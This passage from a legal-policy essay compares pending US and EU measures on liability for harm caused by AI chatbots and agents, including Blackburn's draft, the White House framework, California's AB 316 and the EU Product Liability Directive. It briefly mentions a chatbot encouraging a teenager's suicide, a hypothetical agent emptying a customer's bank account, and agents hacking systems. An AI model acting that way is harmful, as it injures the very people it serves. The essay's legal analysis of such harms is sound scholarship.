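Senator Marsha Blackburn went further in March 2026 with a 300-page discussion draft. It would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft would also give chatbot developers a duty of care and declare that training on copyrighted work without permission isn't fair use. The fair use provision would reverse the main result in both Bartz and Kadrey.

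Two days later the White House published its own four-page framework, which differs from Blackburn's draft on copyright, developer liability and Section 230 (National Law Review, *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). The White House wants the courts to decide whether training infringes copyright, and asked Congress not to interfere (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). It was less willing to leave injuries to judges, and recommended that states not hold developers liable when a third party uses a model unlawfully. Tran (2026) examines this recommendation in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*

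This shield would matter most in the shooting cases. It wouldn't obviously cover the Raines' suit, because nobody else committed a crime. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* describes the shield as a limit on state penalties for other people's unlawful conduct, and a judge might not regard compensation for a grieving family as a penalty.

The White House proposed the shield five days before the Supreme Court decided Cox, so it wasn't modelled on that ruling, but it would produce roughly the same result. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares it to the statutory defences that protect gunmakers. The gun statute has exceptions, and Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson depended on one that required proof of aiding and abetting. If Congress gave AI developers a similar shield with a similar exception,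 judges would have to decide how much help to a criminal makes a developer liable, and developers would cite Cox in their defence. A statute that limited liability could therefore make the copyright precedent more important to injured people than it is now.

Congress could also offer developers immunity if they meet certain conditions. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this approach the "carrot" and ordinary liability the "stick". Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, for example, would protect developers that publish technical details of their models, but only when a professional such as a doctor uses the model to serve a client. That protection would not cover a case in which a teenager talks to ChatGPT on his own.

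### What a federal override would do to tort claims

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. As Bloomberg Government argued, the order doesn't free companies from lawsuits. A president can't repeal state negligence law by order, so any override has to come from Congress.

The most detailed version is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years, and it wouldn't affect laws of general applicability, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive. Copyright law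 would also survive. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal safety framework so far but thinks its override is so sweeping that the draft is harmful overall.

Injured people could still lose some evidence. According to Trahan's office, the laws the draft would override include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Copyright owners use these summaries to check whether a company copied their work, and an injured person's family could use them to check whether a model was trained on hazardous material.

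A clause that preserves tort claims doesn't always save them. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a driver hurt in a crash sued because her car had no airbag. Congress had written that a carmaker could meet federal safety standards and still be liable at common law. The Supreme Court blocked the suit anyway, by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal agency had deliberately allowed a range of safeguards and a family claimed that only one of them was acceptable. The Great American AI Act would give that argument little support. It would mainly require large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to audits, and a jury's view of how a chatbot should treat a suicidal boy wouldn't conflict with those requirements.

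A separate Senate draft might have a larger effect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on developers for catastrophic risks, let the government block a model's release, and override state AI laws. If officials reviewed a model and allowed its release, its developer could argue that a state jury should not be allowed to find it unsafe. In 2008 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for medical devices that federal regulators had individually approved, but it was applying a statute that expressly barred additional state requirements. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September, so people outside the talks could not know whether ordinary negligence claims would survive.

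### California and the autonomous machine

California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026, less than a year after Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced it. When a plaintiff claims that an AI caused harm, the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. So if an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, its developer can't defend itself by saying that the agent made its own decision.

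The statute doesn't create liability. A plaintiff still has to prove a complete claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another person. OpenAI could therefore go on arguing in San Francisco that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

AB 316 separates injury law from copyright on one point. Cablevision's copyright defence was stronger because its recorder responded to customers automatically. In a California injury case, a defendant can no longer argue that the machine caused the harm on its own, but can still argue that the user caused it, which is the part of the copyright argument that developers mostly rely on. The federal drafts probably threaten AB 316 more than they threaten ordinary negligence law, because AB 316 applies only to AI. It would have a good chance of surviving under the Great American AI Act, since it concerns harm rather than how companies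 develop models.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Every bill the old Congress hasn't passed by then, including the AI LEAD Act, will lapse. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner. Cruz and John Thune, the Republicans running the Senate negotiations, will lose their positions as committee chairman and majority leader.

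Members of Congress from both parties already have AI liability proposals. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that Trahan had drafted a "CLAIM Act" on developers' liability for harm by their AI agents. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own plan for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). These newer proposals are about agents that break into systems or do other damage, so they may not help the family of someone who died after talking to a chatbot.

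Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Trump could still veto it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his former AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The legal experts she cites doubt that existing law is strong enough and note that there are few precedents.

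The elections have probably done more to prevent a liability shield than to create a new right to sue. Democrats can refuse to pass the shield, but they can't enact a new right to sue without either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. For the next two years, then, the most likely federal policy on chatbot injuries is to let courts apply existing law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that one witness, law professor Paul Ohm, praised the common law for adapting to new situations but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

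### The European directive

Under the EU's new directive, OpenAI's argument about services would fail because software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The national laws implementing the directive will apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026. An older chatbot stays under the 1985 rules unless the developer substantially modifies it, which retraining might do. The 1985 rules never made clear whether software counted as a product.

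The manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't at fault. For software, the manufacturer is the developer or anyone who sells it under their own name. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. If a company built a tutoring app on OpenAI's model and the model made the app dangerous, a family could sue both companies. A court can reduce a manufacturer's liability if the victim was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. An attacker's crime would therefore be a weaker defence than in the United States, provided the family first proved that the chatbot was defective.

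A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once the claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

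This could change the result in the earlier example, where a more careful chatbot would have saved 36 per cent of the young people who died. That was too few for American parents to win on the figures alone. In Germany, parents who had proved the defect could ask the court to presume that it caused their son's death, since suicide is a typical result of a chatbot that encourages it. The developer would then have to prove that the son would have died anyway. A 64 per cent probability might not be enough, because German courts normally require something much closer to certainty.

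The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, such as a songwriter's lost royalties. Only people, not companies, can claim under it.

The directive's weak point for chatbots is that information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will say that a chatbot's answer is information too, while a family will say that the software that wrote it was defective. This is close to the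 American argument over *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and the directive doesn't clearly resolve it.

European courts can use other laws where the directive doesn't apply. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

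In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second statute, the AI Liability Directive, to cover these other claims. It would have made negligence easier to prove when an AI system caused harm, including discrimination and other losses outside the product rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Those claims still depend on each country's law.

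EU law specifies who is liable for a dangerous product and when the company has to disprove a claim, so a copyright ruling like GEMA v. OpenAI adds little on those points. American state courts have to answer the same questions case by case, which gives a lawyer who can't find a good injury precedent more reason to look for one in copyright.

### Do legislators copy the courts?

Legislators often reuse categories that judges developed. The DMCA's takedown rules resemble Netcom, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act draws on a model product liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators. The AI LEAD Act's alternative design test and malfunction rule would be familiar to any injury lawyer. The EU kept the standard from its 1985 directive, which is the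 safety that people are "entitled to expect." Familiar terms are easier to agree on, and judges already know how to apply them. On this view, early rulings keep their influence even after a statute replaces them.

The opposing argument is that legislators usually act because they dislike what the courts have done. Congress passed Section 230 to overturn Stratton Oakmont, and the gun statute to stop a series of lawsuits. Blackburn's draft would likewise overturn the fair use rulings. Sometimes Congress doesn't act at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has written secondary liability rules into patent law but has always left those rules to judges in copyright.

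Both arguments are partly right, because a statute can reverse a court's result while keeping its concepts. The AI LEAD Act would rule out the argument that AI is a service but keep defect, foreseeability and proximate cause. Those concepts all come from injury law, however. None of the injury proposals described here uses "transformative" purpose or volitional conduct as a test, so even legislators who borrow from the courts seem unlikely to borrow from copyright rulings.

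| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Room left for copyright rulings in injury suits |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | In a Senate committee | Considerable: Section 230, free speech and causation stay open |
| Section 230 exception for generative AI | The 2023 bill lapsed | Some: causation and free speech stay open, but it no longer matters under Section 230 who wrote the answer |
| Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft | Little once Section 230 is gone, and no fair use victory for developers to cite |
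| Shield for third parties' crimes | White House recommendation | Possibly more than now, if exceptions depend on how much the developer helped |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | As much as now |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Most of it: the developer can blame the user but not the AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed from 9 December | Almost none, except perhaps on whether an answer is information |

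No single pending American measure would make the copyright precedents irrelevant. The AI LEAD Act combined with an exception to Section 230 would come closest. Neither would stop families from using evidence from copyright cases, and the AI LEAD Act would make some of it more valuable, because parents who have to propose a safer design would have more reason to quote what OpenAI said in the Manhattan copyright litigation about the requests ChatGPT can refuse.
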